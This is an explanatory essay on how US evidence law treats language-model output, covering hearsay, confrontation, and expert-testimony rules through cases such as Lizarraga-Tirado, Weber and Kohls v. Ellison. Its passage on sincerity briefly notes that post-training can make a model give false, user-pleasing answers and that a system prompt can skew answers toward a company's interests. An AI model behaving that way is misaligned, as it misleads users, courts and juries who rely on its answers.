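Even if the shop has kept a complete record and nobody doubts that the model produced the $420,000 figure, the construction company can object that the shop wants the jury to believe something written outside the courtroom by a source that never took an oath. That objection would probably keep out a neighbor's letter containing the same figure. It fails against a language model's statement under current US law, because the definition of hearsay covers only statements made by a person.

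### Only a person can make a hearsay statement

Rule 801 defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. It defines a statement as a person's assertion, and the declarant as "the person who made the statement". A language model is not a person, so its own output cannot be hearsay, even though the printout meets the rest of the definition. An amendment to Rule 801 was due to take effect on December 1, 2026, according to Furman, but it concerns witnesses' own earlier inconsistent statements and does not change these definitions.

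*Machine Testimony* (2017), by the law professor Andrea Roth, opens with the leading case, *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote area near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally reentering the United States. He said he was on the Mexican side when they arrested him. An officer testified that she had taken a GPS reading, and Google Earth placed a labeled marker at those coordinates, north of the border. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the marker was a "clear assertion" and would be "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because the program had placed it. The court left doubts about accuracy to the authentication rules and to judicial notice, which lets a judge accept a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute.

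The hearsay rule covers only statements made by a person, so defendants have argued that a machine's output is really the statement of its programmer or operator. Many courts have rejected this argument. In 2007 the Fourth Circuit noted that the technicians who ran a blood test could not say from their own knowledge whether the blood contained drugs. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2014 about a red-light camera, since nobody had been watching the intersection. The argument is even weaker for a language model, whose developers have probably never heard of the shop. But the Delaware Supreme Court excluded MapQuest's driving estimates as hearsay in 2008, and a driving estimate is more like an estimate of lost sales than a marker on a map is.

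Google Earth should put the marker in the same place every time for the same coordinates, and anyone with a good paper map can check it. The shop's figure has neither advantage, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning still applies to it, because that reasoning depends only on whether a person made the assertion.

### The right to confront witnesses

In criminal trials, the exemption also affects the defendant's Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally cannot use an absent person's "testimonial" statement (roughly, one made with a prosecution in view) unless the person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. The Ninth Circuit held that the Google Earth marker did not violate this right because it was not hearsay. In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted,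 John Siffert, a member of the rules committee, and two colleagues take the same view of machine output in general. If they are right, the confrontation right would not stop a police officer from testifying that a chatbot had named the defendant as the burglar.

The Supreme Court has been stricter when a person vouches for a laboratory result. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), it held that prosecutors could not rely on a drug analyst's sworn certificate without calling the analyst. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), it held that they could not call a colleague in place of the analyst who had certified a blood-alcohol reading. The Court did not decide whether prosecutors could use the machine's printout on its own because, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion, the state had not offered it that way.

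These cases limit what prosecutors can do with a written certificate about a model. Capra told the committee that every federal circuit has rejected confrontation challenges to certificates that authenticate business records, and that a certificate raises no problem if it only authenticates an existing record. A certificate stating that a model identifies burglars accurately would go well beyond authentication and would closely resemble the one in *Melendez-Diaz*.

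The Supreme Court rejected another argument in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). The analyst who had tested the suspected drugs had left the laboratory, so a different expert testified and relayed her notes to support his opinion. Arizona argued that the notes only explained his reasoning, but the Court held that they supported his opinion only if they were true. It sent the case back for the Arizona courts to consider whether the notes were testimonial. Lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without revealing its contents. According to Furman, most seem to think that *Smith* forbids this too, and the rules committee has put off any change to the rule on what experts may rely on.

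A language model might summarize the absent analyst's notes for the expert to read out. Under current law, the analyst would still be a witness, though the model would not. If her notes are testimonial, the defendant should still have the right to question her.

Roth would go further and treat some machines as witnesses, particularly proprietary software created for litigation. Otherwise, she argues, the state can avoid responsibility for an accusation by having a machine make it, and can shape the evidence while hiding how the software works. She compares this to the affidavits officials once collected in private, a practice that worried the framers of the Constitution. Since nobody can confront a machine face to face, she thinks the defendant should have a right to impeach it (attack its credibility) in some meaningful way. Her view would require the Supreme Court to accept that something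 other than a person can be a witness, which it has not done.

### The dangers of hearsay in a language model

Some courts and scholars assume that machines avoid the problems that justify the hearsay rule. Roth agrees that machine output is not hearsay but rejects this explanation. She describes "black box dangers" that correspond to the dangers of human testimony: falsehood by design, inarticulateness and analytical error. Her examples are mostly breath testers, DNA software and similar devices, so it is worth asking how each of the four classical dangers applies to a language model.

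**Perception.** A model may misread the shop's accounts, just as a neighbor may, for instance by mistaking a column of refunds for sales in a scanned ledger. But often the model has observed nothing about the event and is working from general text. Roth's broader term, analytical error, covers this better. It includes wrong assumptions by programmers and training examples that are too few or too unlike the case at hand. For example, a model trained mostly on reports about city shopping streets may assess a small-town hardware shop poorly.

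**Memory.** Roth's view that machines might be incapable of memory loss is reasonable for a thermometer but not for a language model. Training adjusts a model's numerical settings rather than storing documents, so the model may later merge details of two similar shops or fill a gap with a plausible number. It may also overlook something on page 3 of a long document that the owner attached. Retrieving the document again reduces errors of recall but doesn't necessarily make the model less likely to overlook something in it.

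**Narration.** Roth imagines an eyewitness who says he is "damn sure" about a suspect and means about 80% sure, while the jurors assume he means 99%. The model's "80% confident" looks more precise, but jurors may still not know what it covers. It could allow for uncertainty about the local economy, or it could assume that the closure caused the whole drop in sales. Jurors may also mistake the $420,000 in lost sales for the owner's lost profit. If the shop pays 60 cents for every dollar of goods it sells, the lost profit is about $168,000 before other costs.

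**Sincerity.** A machine can give false information without any intent to deceive. Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during tests. In an experiment that Roth cites, robots competing for food learned, without being programmed to, to suppress signals that would have led other robots to the food. Post-training can also lead a language model to give false information if graders reward answers that please the user. A company could also write a system prompt that favors its own interests.

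So the exemption for machines depends on the wording of Rule 801, and a model can fail in all four ways. A different objection is that only beings that can be honest can be credible. HKU Law (2026) summarizes an article on the UK's Criminal Justice Act 2003 which argues that a chatbot cannot have a moral motivation, so judges cannot justifiably believe its statements as testimony. Roth replies to such arguments that the need to test a source shouldn't depend on whether it can make moral judgments. Her answer is more useful to a court, since people believe thermometers, which have no morals, provided someone has checked them.

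### Roth's safeguards

Roth nevertheless opposes a general ban on risky machine evidence modeled on the hearsay rule. That rule relies on the oath, physical presence and cross-examination, which don't suit machines. Courts also turned to machines partly because human witnesses are fallible, so it would be odd to exclude machine evidence more readily than human testimony. And she thinks the hearsay rule already excludes too much relevant evidence, with exceptions based more on tradition than on research.

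She proposes instead to give jurors the information they need to judge the machine. Long before a trial, developers would test the software under set protocols, and people with competing interests would help choose its assumptions. Before trial, the opponent could run the machine with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and could obtain its earlier outputs and sometimes its source code. The judge would check both the method and the software that implements it. At trial, the opponent could impeach the machine with inconsistent results or evidence of its designers' bias. Lawmakers could require the people who designed the machine or entered its data to testify in some cases. Judges could warn jurors about machines that people tend to trust too much, and the law could require corroboration for the riskiest ones.

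Reviewing source code has been valuable for simpler machines. When experts reviewed the code of the Alcotest 7110 breath tester, they found it generally reliable but identified several shortcomings, and in 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered changes to guard against misleadingly high readings. The construction company would learn much less from a language model's code, because the answer depends mostly on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a program. It would benefit more from being allowed to rerun the shop's question with a different news report attached.

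### People's statements inside the answer

Even if the model is not a declarant, its answer may contain statements by people who are. Suppose the printout continues, "A local newspaper reported that the works cut nearby shops' sales by 30%." If the shop offers that sentence to prove that sales fell by 30%, it is offering the reporter's statement, and the reporter may only have repeated what shopkeepers said. Rule 805 requires an exception for each layer of hearsay, and the model's involvement is not an exception. Roth calls a machine in this role a conduit for other people's assertions.

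Human statements are harder to deal with when they affect the answer without appearing in it. *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, from internetcases, describes a Tennessee insurance case, *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, in which the insurer offered a wind report from a system that combined storm models, AI, radar data and "real-world observations". The policyholder objected that the report was hearsay. Radar readings are not a person's statements, but any observations from people who wrote down what they saw are, even though the report may have blended them into a single wind speed.

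The shop's owner could make a personal opinion look like independent evidence in the same way. If the owner types that the shop "must have lost at least $400,000" and the model answers with $420,000, the shop should not be able to present that figure as a second source's view. The owner can testify about the loss directly and face questions about it, as the officer in *Lizarraga-Tirado* did about the coordinates she had entered.

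In English criminal cases, a machine's representation of a fact is inadmissible as evidence of that fact if its accuracy depends on information that a person supplied, unless someone proves that the information was accurate (Criminal Justice Act 2003, section 129). A prosecutor who offered a model's calculation would therefore have to prove that the numbers someone typed in were correct. US federal law has no equivalent rule, and one would be useful.

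A court cannot treat training text this way, because it could not identify the many people whose sentences shaped the model's answer, let alone find a hearsay exception for each. Roth compares a machine's programmer to an expert's doctoral adviser, who shapes the expert's opinions but does not have to testify. The comparison also works for training text, as long as the model is generalizing. But models sometimes reproduce a passage from their training text almost word for word. The court then has the original writer's statement before it, with no citation to alert anyone.

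### Bellin's proposal to widen the definition

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the best solution is to bring AI within the hearsay rule. According to the abstract of his forthcoming article, posted on Legal Theory Blog in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), existing rules already deal with most AI evidence. Experts have to show that their AI tools are reliable, and courts have ways to detect and deter forgeries. But no rule "squarely prevents" an ordinary witness, such as a victim or a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

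The other obvious rules don't close this gap. A witness must have personal knowledge, but the officer does know what appeared on the screen. Rule 701 restricts the opinions of ordinary witnesses, but the officer can say she is reporting ChatGPT's conclusion and has no opinion of her own. A judge could exclude the testimony under Rule 403, but that rule favors admitting evidence. The shop's owner could use the same gap to testify, "I asked the model, and it said we lost $420,000."

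Bellin points out that the hearsay rule already solves this problem when the source is another person, whom he calls the most complex machine of all. He would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, so that the same ban would apply but the exceptions to the rule would admit the acceptable ones. He prefers this to proposed Rule 707, which he says "did not survive its public comment period". That is a little too strong, because the committee revised the draft and continued to study it, although its prospects now look poor.

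Drafters would have to change more than the word "person" in Rule 801, because the rule also requires that the person intended to assert something, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a language model intends anything. Drafters would also have to define AI. A broad definition might cover the Google Earth marker and reverse the result in *Lizarraga-Tirado*, unless a hearsay exception or judicial notice applied.

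The existing exceptions would sort AI statements roughly as follows.

| Provision | Why courts accept such statements from people | AI output that might qualify | The shop's printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing party's statement, Rule 801(d)(2) | A party cannot fairly object to its own words | An answer from the construction company's own website chatbot, offered against the company | No, the shop is offering it for its own benefit |
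| Present sense impression, Rule 803(1) | The speaker has no time to forget or invent | A car's log entry recording a pedestrian as its sensors detect one | No, it looks back over several months |
| Business record, Rule 803(6) | Businesses depend on their routine records | Daily totals from a system that counts stock | No, the owner asked the question for a lawsuit |
| Market reports, Rule 803(17) | The public or a trade generally relies on them | A published price index that AI compiles | Probably not, since one answer is not a published compilation |
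| Residual exception, Rule 807 | The circumstances show that the statement is trustworthy | Output from a well-tested system when no better evidence exists | Discussed below |

Some of these results are sensible. A company that uses a chatbot to answer questions on its behalf should be held to the answers. A Canadian tribunal took that view of liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong information about fares.

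Haub Advocacy notes that the hearsay rules were developed for human speech, and several exceptions make little sense without a human speaker. One admits a statement made under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that a shocked person has no time to make up a lie, but an AI system is never shocked. The exception for present sense impressions does apply to a car's log, but it depends on timing, so it could admit the log even if the car often mistakes mailboxes for pedestrians. A lawyer could also argue that Rule 803(17) covers chatbot answers, because so many people consult chatbots that the public "generally" relies on them. A judge who accepted that argument would be admitting the answers because the product is popular.

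### The shop's figure under Rules 807 and 806

If Bellin's definition became law, the shop would probably have to rely on the residual exception, Rule 807. It would have to convince the judge that the statement more likely than not meets two requirements. The statement must have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, given how it was produced and any corroborating evidence, and it must be stronger evidence on the point than anything else the shop could obtain through reasonable efforts. The shop would also have to give written notice that includes the declarant's name, which for a model ought to mean the exact version.

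The printout does badly on the first requirement. The owner wanted a large number, chose the wording and could have discarded other answers. The ledgers corroborate the fall in sales, but not the 5% growth that the $420,000 figure is based on.

The shop might corroborate the 5% by showing that sales at similar shops on open streets grew by that much, but then it would have better evidence than the model, and the printout would fail the second requirement. Even without those figures, a business claiming $420,000 can reasonably hire an economist. A judge might interpret "reasonable efforts" more generously for a street vendor who is claiming $2,000 and can't reasonably hire one, but the vendor would still have to show that the model's estimate is trustworthy.

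Rule 807 would work better for a model's routine calculations. Suppose the owner uses a model every month to add up the ledgers, and a fire then destroys the ledgers and all the copies. The model's saved total of $1.05 million may be the best evidence left. The owner produced it routinely, before any lawsuit, and an expert can test the same version of the model on other ledgers to see how often it adds correctly. A judge could admit that total and still exclude the estimate of what the shop would have sold.

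If the judge admitted either figure as hearsay, Rule 806 would let the construction company attack the declarant's credibility as though the declarant had testified. The company could show that the model had no access to comparable shops' sales, or that it gave $290,000 when someone asked again. The rule doesn't require giving the declarant a chance to explain the inconsistency.

Jurors would need some help with this kind of attack, because a model that draws its words at random will routinely contradict itself. When a human witness changes a story, people reasonably suspect that something is wrong. With the made-up probabilities used earlier, the model picks $420,000 on 45% of attempts, so the chance that at least one of five further attempts gives another figure is 1 − 0.45⁵, or about 98%. The company should therefore have to present all its attempts, just as the shop should.

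Under Rule 608, a lawyer attacking a witness's character may ask about past lies but generally can't bring in other evidence to prove them. If judges treated a model's past errors the same way, they would exclude its record on other questions, which is the most useful evidence about it. They should instead treat those errors as evidence of limited ability, like poor eyesight, which a lawyer may prove with documents or other witnesses.

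Rule 806 does not apply to the shop's printout because the printout is not hearsay. The draft note to proposed Rule 707 suggests that an opponent might still impeach AI output in a way "akin to Rule 806". A judge could allow this today by treating the other answers as relevant evidence.

### The argument from cross-examination

The rules committee considered the hearsay rule and set it aside. Furman's report explains that the rule is probably inapplicable because "the solution to hearsay is cross-examination", which is impossible with AI. The idea is that the hearsay rule pushes a party to bring the speaker to court. If the shop offers a neighbor's remark, the judge can tell it to call the neighbor, but there is nobody to call when it offers the model's answer. A lawyer could type questions to the model in front of the jury, but the replies would be more output of the same kind and might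 not reveal how the model reached its first answer.

If the hearsay rule didn't apply to a model's statements because nobody can cross-examine a model, it wouldn't apply to a dead neighbor's statements either, but it does. And if the absence of cross-examination is what makes second-hand statements dangerous, it seems strange to exempt a source that nobody can ever cross-examine. Hearsay law also has solutions other than cross-examination. Many exceptions admit a statement because of the circumstances in which someone made it, even if that person could easily come to court.

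The committee's better argument, in the same report, is that unreliable AI resembles an unreliable expert. The hearsay exceptions mainly guard against lying and forgetting. They do little to test whether an estimate follows from good data and a sound method, which is the main problem with the $420,000. Rule 702 addresses that directly. Under Bellin's approach, judges would have to ask about data and method under the vague word "trustworthiness", and different judges might ask different questions.

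Roth gives another reason for caution in her later work *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, where she argues that courts examine absent human declarants too lightly as well, so moving AI into their category would not by itself lead to proper scrutiny. The legal scholars Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn have proposed a different kind of hearsay rule that would let opponents "directly scrutinize" a standardized process. In her reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination*, Roth welcomes that idea but rejects their view that courtroom safeguards add little to such evidence. A hearsay rule for AI would be more convincing if it included a similar right, so that the construction company could run its own tests on the model before the judge ruled.

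Bellin's approach covers some statements that the committee's proposed Rule 707 would miss, because the rule applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Suppose the owner testifies that, according to the model, the street closed on March 3. An ordinary witness could give that date without expertise, so Rule 707 would not apply. Under a wider definition of hearsay, the judge could tell the shop to produce the city permit or a witness who saw the barriers go up.

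## When an expert witness relies on a model

If the shop hires an economist to estimate its loss, she will have to take the oath, answer the construction company's questions and satisfy Rule 702. But she may have used a language model herself. If she did, the judge must decide how much of the $420,000 estimate is her own opinion, and whether the part that came from the model is reliable enough for a jury to hear.

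### From Frye to the current Rule 702

American courts have changed their test for expert evidence several times. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant offered the results of a blood-pressure test as evidence that he was telling the truth. The trial judge excluded it, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision because specialists had not yet generally accepted the test. General acceptance became the standard in most of the country, and New York and several other states still use it.

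The Supreme Court replaced that standard for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. The Court told judges to examine the expert's method and suggested five questions. Has anyone tested the method? Have other specialists reviewed it in print? How often is it wrong? Do any standards control its use? Do specialists generally accept it? Judges may ask other questions, and a method can pass without a good answer to all five.

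In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on chemicals at work, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received huge doses. The Court upheld the exclusion of their opinions because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. It also told appeals courts to defer to trial judges on such rulings. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended *Daubert* from scientists to all experts. The witness, an engineer, said he could tell, largely by looking at and feeling a tire, that a defect had made it fail.

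A 2000 amendment added these ideas to Rule 702. The 2023 amendment put the "more likely than not" standard into the text and requires the expert's opinion itself to reflect a reliable application of the method. The drafters wanted to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. If the economist's method is accurate only to within $100,000, she should not tell the jury that the loss was exactly $420,000.

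### What an expert may rely on

Under Rule 703, the economist may rely on an inadmissible chatbot answer only if experts in her field would reasonably rely on one. The accountants' organization AICPA & CIMA publishes advice that an expert should never trust AI research without checking its sources and confirming the results. By that standard, the economist can use the model's answer as a lead but can't rest her opinion on it until she has checked it.

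Courts have long had to decide how far an expert can vouch for an assistant's work. In *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), a groundwater specialist based his opinion on computer models that his colleagues had built. He admitted that he was not an expert in such models, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of his testimony. The court reasoned that assistants may gather data for an expert, but that an expert can't simply pass on professional judgments from outside his own field. A language model that copies numbers out of ledgers is gathering data. If it also estimates what the shop would have sold with the street open, that takes professional judgment, and the economist must be able to defend that estimate herself.

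Rule 703 also limits what she can repeat in court. The shop may show the jury inadmissible material she relied on only if its value in helping jurors evaluate her opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. This reverses the balance in Rule 403, which favors admission. So if the judge has excluded the owner's printout, the economist generally can't tell the jury that a model reached the same figure, though the construction company may ask her about it.

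### Helpfulness

Rule 702(a) requires that the expert's own specialized knowledge help the jury. An economist who types the owner's question into a language model and copies out the reply contributes no specialized knowledge of their own.

*Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025) is an easy case for admitting an expert's testimony. Joseph Ferlito bought a maul, a heavy axe for splitting wood, and sued the retailer over its design. His expert, Mark Lehnert, proposed an alternative design. Lehnert consulted ChatGPT only after finishing his report, and its answer matched his opinion. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (Cooper, Harmon and Donato, 2025) reports that the retailer argued the testimony was unreliable, but Judge Gary Brown allowed it. According to Expert Witness Profiler's *Intellectual Property Expert's Opinion as to a Safer Design*, Brown saw a problem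 only when experts "abdicate their independent judgment" in favor of ready-made answers.

Brown's ruling makes sense because Lehnert's opinion would have been the same if he had never used ChatGPT. For the same reason, ChatGPT's agreement should not have counted in his favor. A single answer that agrees with the expert is weak confirmation, especially if the question reveals what the expert hopes to hear.

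### Sufficient facts or data

Rule 702(b) requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts or data, which a nonexistent source can't provide. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

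JD Supra's *New Question for Expert Witness* reports that Hancock wrote bullet points and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to turn them into paragraphs. One set of points ended with "[cite]". Hancock said that he had meant this as a reminder to himself, and that the model had filled in references. In January 2025 the judge excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. But she did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) notes.

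Another federal court was more lenient with an expert named Sawyer, who had also cited nonexistent sources that an AI tool produced. In a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, the court did not exclude his opinions, because it thought they otherwise came from a reliable scientific method. It suggested that he might have to face cross-examination about the fake sources and that his side might have to pay costs. A second judge never reviewed the merits of that decision because she had already ended the case on other grounds.

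A judge could strike out the false citations and ask whether the remaining sources support the opinion. That would preserve the testimony of an expert with one bad reference among fifty good ones. But the judge should also ask why the expert didn't catch the false citations. An expert who didn't notice that an article was invented may not have checked the real ones either. The Sawyer ruling relied partly on the jury's role in judging an expert's credibility, but since the 2023 amendment, the jury's role can't replace the judge's own finding that the opinion is reliable.

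A model can also cause an expert to miss real facts. In a pollution suit over a fuel terminal in New Haven, the Conservation Law Foundation's expert is Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter documents that Shell had handed over, and she testified that she had used "AI as a sieve". In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. According to the law firm Dechert, this was apparently the first such order by a federal court.

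District Judge Vernon Oliver upheld that order in November 2026. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that he added a reason: prompts used to choose which documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for her opinions, which the civil procedure rules require her report to include. The foundation has until December 18 to comply, but nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

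Oliver was right to treat the filter as part of the basis for her opinions. Suppose a model discards 9,500 of 10,000 documents. The expert reads a random sample of 200 of those and finds that four are relevant. That is 2%, so the model probably discarded about 190 relevant documents. An expert who hasn't made a check like this can't say whether the documents she read give a fair picture.

### Reliable method

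In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), the beneficiary of a family trust complained that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a house in the Bahamas years earlier and invested the money. His damages expert, Charles Ranson, had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. Ranson could not say what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used or how it worked. He insisted that people in his field generally accepted such tools, but he couldn't name a publication that supported this.

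Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking what $250,000 invested in a Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

The highest and lowest figures differ by only about 0.3%, which would rarely matter to an award of damages. The more serious problem is that Schopf's opinion doesn't give the correct figure, which anyone with the fund's past returns can work out in a spreadsheet. All three figures could be wrong by $100,000 even though they are close together.

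He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and whether its calculations were good enough for court. The replies were cheerful but included advice to check with experts, from which Schopf inferred that the developers recognized the need for human supervision. He may be right, but the advice is poor evidence about Copilot's accuracy, because a developer can attach the same advice to a good calculator or a bad one.

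Schopf had admitted Ranson's reports over the trustee's objection, but he gave Ranson's damages figures no credit. Most of his reasons did not involve AI. Ranson had calculated damages from a date more than three years too early, left out the proceeds when the house finally sold for $485,000, and skipped the analysis that he himself called the industry standard because it cost too much. Schopf then held that in future a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should be subject to a *Frye* hearing.

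His definition of AI covers any "computational mechanism" that simulates human intelligence, which could include a lot of ordinary software. *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the court didn't need a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions, and one who asks a chatbot should hand over the questions. This approach is better because it doesn't require deciding which programs count as AI.

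In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a surgeon's patent suit over spinal implants, Judge Richard Andrews excluded a damages expert's opinion under Rule 702 in March 2025. Riper and Shah (2025) report in *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony* that the expert had relied on third-party data analysis tools. The law firm Panitch Schwarze states the lesson in the title of its note, *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information*. That reasoning would apply to a language model even if the tools in this case were not language models. Karpan (2025) reports in *Jury Issues Mixed Verdict In Surgeon's NuVasive Patent Fight* that damages were still undecided when the jury returned a mixed verdict in April, because Andrews had already rejected the surgeon's bid for $61.8 million.

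### Reliable application

Even a sound method fails Rule 702(d) if the expert applies it badly, for example by starting from the conclusion he wants. In a Texas state case that ended in August 2026, an expert's prompts suggested that he did this. An explosion at the Watson Grinding plant in Houston killed three people in 2020, and survivors sued 3M, which was responsible for maintaining the plant's gas detection system. 3M paid Josh Autenrieth of Knighthawk Engineering $90,000 for a 30-page report.

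One of the survivors' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like AI output. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), Autenrieth's deposition then stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of ChatGPT logs. He had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment to ChatGPT and asked, "what am I looking at?" He had also asked it for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault", according to court documents quoted in 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*.

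3M tried to disqualify its own expert, but the survivors' lawyers called him to the stand. He admitted that ChatGPT had written most of the report and defended his credentials, according to Irish Legal News. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 people, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). Nobody can say how much the prompts affected the verdict, which 3M plans to appeal.

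Fixing the conclusion at 0% in the prompt was worse than using ChatGPT to write the report. Lawyers have long helped experts draft reports, and a model can help too, as long as the opinion is the expert's own. But an expert's method has to be capable of producing an answer the client doesn't want, and it can't do that if the instructions set the conclusion in advance, whether they go to a chatbot or a junior engineer.

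### Why courts have excluded opinions

| Case | Use of the tool | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Ellison* | Finding sources and drafting | Invented content | Excluded |
| Dr. Sawyer's report | Finding sources | Invented content | Not excluded |
| *Jackson v. NuVasive* | Data analysis | Opacity: the expert did not understand the source | Excluded |
| *Matter of Weber* | Checking a calculation | Opacity and a lost record, besides many other errors | Admitted, but the judge gave it no credit |
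| Conservation Law Foundation case | Selecting documents | Incomplete record | Disclosure ordered |
| *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* | Checking a finished opinion | None that the judge found serious | Allowed |
| Watson Grinding trial | Writing most of the report | Prompts that asked for a conclusion | The other side used it against 3M |

None of these courts excluded an opinion solely because the expert had lost the record. *Weber* comes closest, but Ranson's figures would have failed anyway. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes penalties ranging from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion.

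Invented content is the easiest of these problems for a judge to detect, because anyone can look up a citation. An opaque analysis is harder to assess, because neither the expert nor the judge can tell by reading it whether it is correct.

### Explanation or testing?

Legal scholars disagree about what an expert must show when nobody can follow a system's reasoning. Jurs and DeVito would require a method that someone can trace from input to conclusion. Feigenson and Carney would accept an opaque system if good independent tests showed that it worked. The choice between these standards would largely determine whether an expert could rely on a language model, because no one can trace an answer through the model's billions of numerical settings.

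*Joiner* gives some support to the stricter view, because a judge can't easily assess the gap between data and conclusion without seeing the steps between them. The drafters' note to the 2000 version of Rule 702 also calls for experts who rely mainly on experience to explain how it leads to their conclusions. Another reason to see the steps is that test results are averages, which can mislead about a particular case. Suppose a model estimates sales accurately for 76 of 80 city shops but only 10 of 20 small-town shops. Its success rate is 86% overall but only 50% for small-town shops. Someone who could see how the model worked might notice that it was treating small-town shops like city shops.

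But under *Daubert*, judges consider whether anyone has tested a method and how often it errs, and the listed factors don't include an explanation of its inner workings. In *Kumho Tire*, the Court imagined a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff, and suggested a judge might ask whether others in the field would accept the tester's preparation. No one would expect the tester to describe what happens in the nose and brain, and a blind test would quickly show whether the skill was real.

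A clear explanation can also make a bad method look good. Dentists who matched bite marks to suspects could point to every feature they had compared, and courts admitted their testimony for decades. Jurors could follow each step but had no way of knowing how often the dentists were wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found that the data did not support the method's basic premises.

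So Feigenson and Carney's position fits *Daubert* better, provided the expert can explain why the tests apply to this shop, even though she can't explain the model's internal settings. *Daubert* also requires a method to fit the facts of the case, and Rule 702(d) requires the expert to apply it reliably to them. If the tests covered only city shops and this one is in a small town, she has not shown that the method is reliable for the question she is answering.

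The strongest evidence would satisfy both camps. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted DNA software after a full *Frye* hearing where experts explained its formulas and discussed peer-reviewed studies. Schopf contrasted that record with the one in *Weber*, which contained no evidence about Copilot's reliability.

Experts can sometimes use an opaque model to produce a method that others can trace. The economist could ask the model to write a program that compares the shop's sales with those of similar shops. She could then read the program, correct it and run it herself, and the construction company could check every step.

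### What the shop's economist would have to show

The expert's burden depends on what she used the model for. If it only added up the ledgers, she can redo the sums in a spreadsheet and testify to the result. If it chose the comparison shops, she needs the prompts, the criteria and the list of shops it rejected, and she should have looked at some of those herself. A model that left out every shop whose sales had fallen would make the closure look much more expensive than it was.

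She would need much more to adopt the model's estimate that the shop would have sold $1.47 million with the street open. She can't test that estimate directly, because the street was closed, but she can test the same version of the model on similar shops whose streets stayed open, giving it the same kind of information and comparing its predictions with their actual sales. Someone other than the developer or the shop should be able to repeat the test.

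Suppose those predictions are usually within 10% of actual sales. For a prediction of $1.47 million, 10% is $147,000. Since the shop sold $1.05 million, the loss could be anywhere from $273,000 to $567,000, or 35% either side of $420,000. The economist would have to give the jury that range, which extends below the model's "80% confident" minimum of $300,000. She would also have to explain why she prefers the model's estimate to a simple comparison with shops on open streets, which could give a much lower figure.

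## When a model's statement is offered without an expert

Suppose the shop decides an economist costs too much. The owner testifies that the printout is genuine and asks the jury to accept the model's figure of $420,000. If an economist had offered the same figure, the judge would first have examined her data and method under Rule 702. No federal rule clearly requires the judge to do the same for the printout.

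Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts, and the owner doesn't claim to be one. Furman describes two ways for AI output to reach a jury without an expert. A party can file a written certificate under Rule 902(13), or call someone who merely "pressed the button", such as a police officer who ran a photograph through facial recognition software without knowing how it works. In both cases the program may be unreliable in ways that are hard to detect. The rules committee drafted Rule 707 so that a party could not avoid the reliability test by offering the output without an expert.

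### The two drafts of Rule 707

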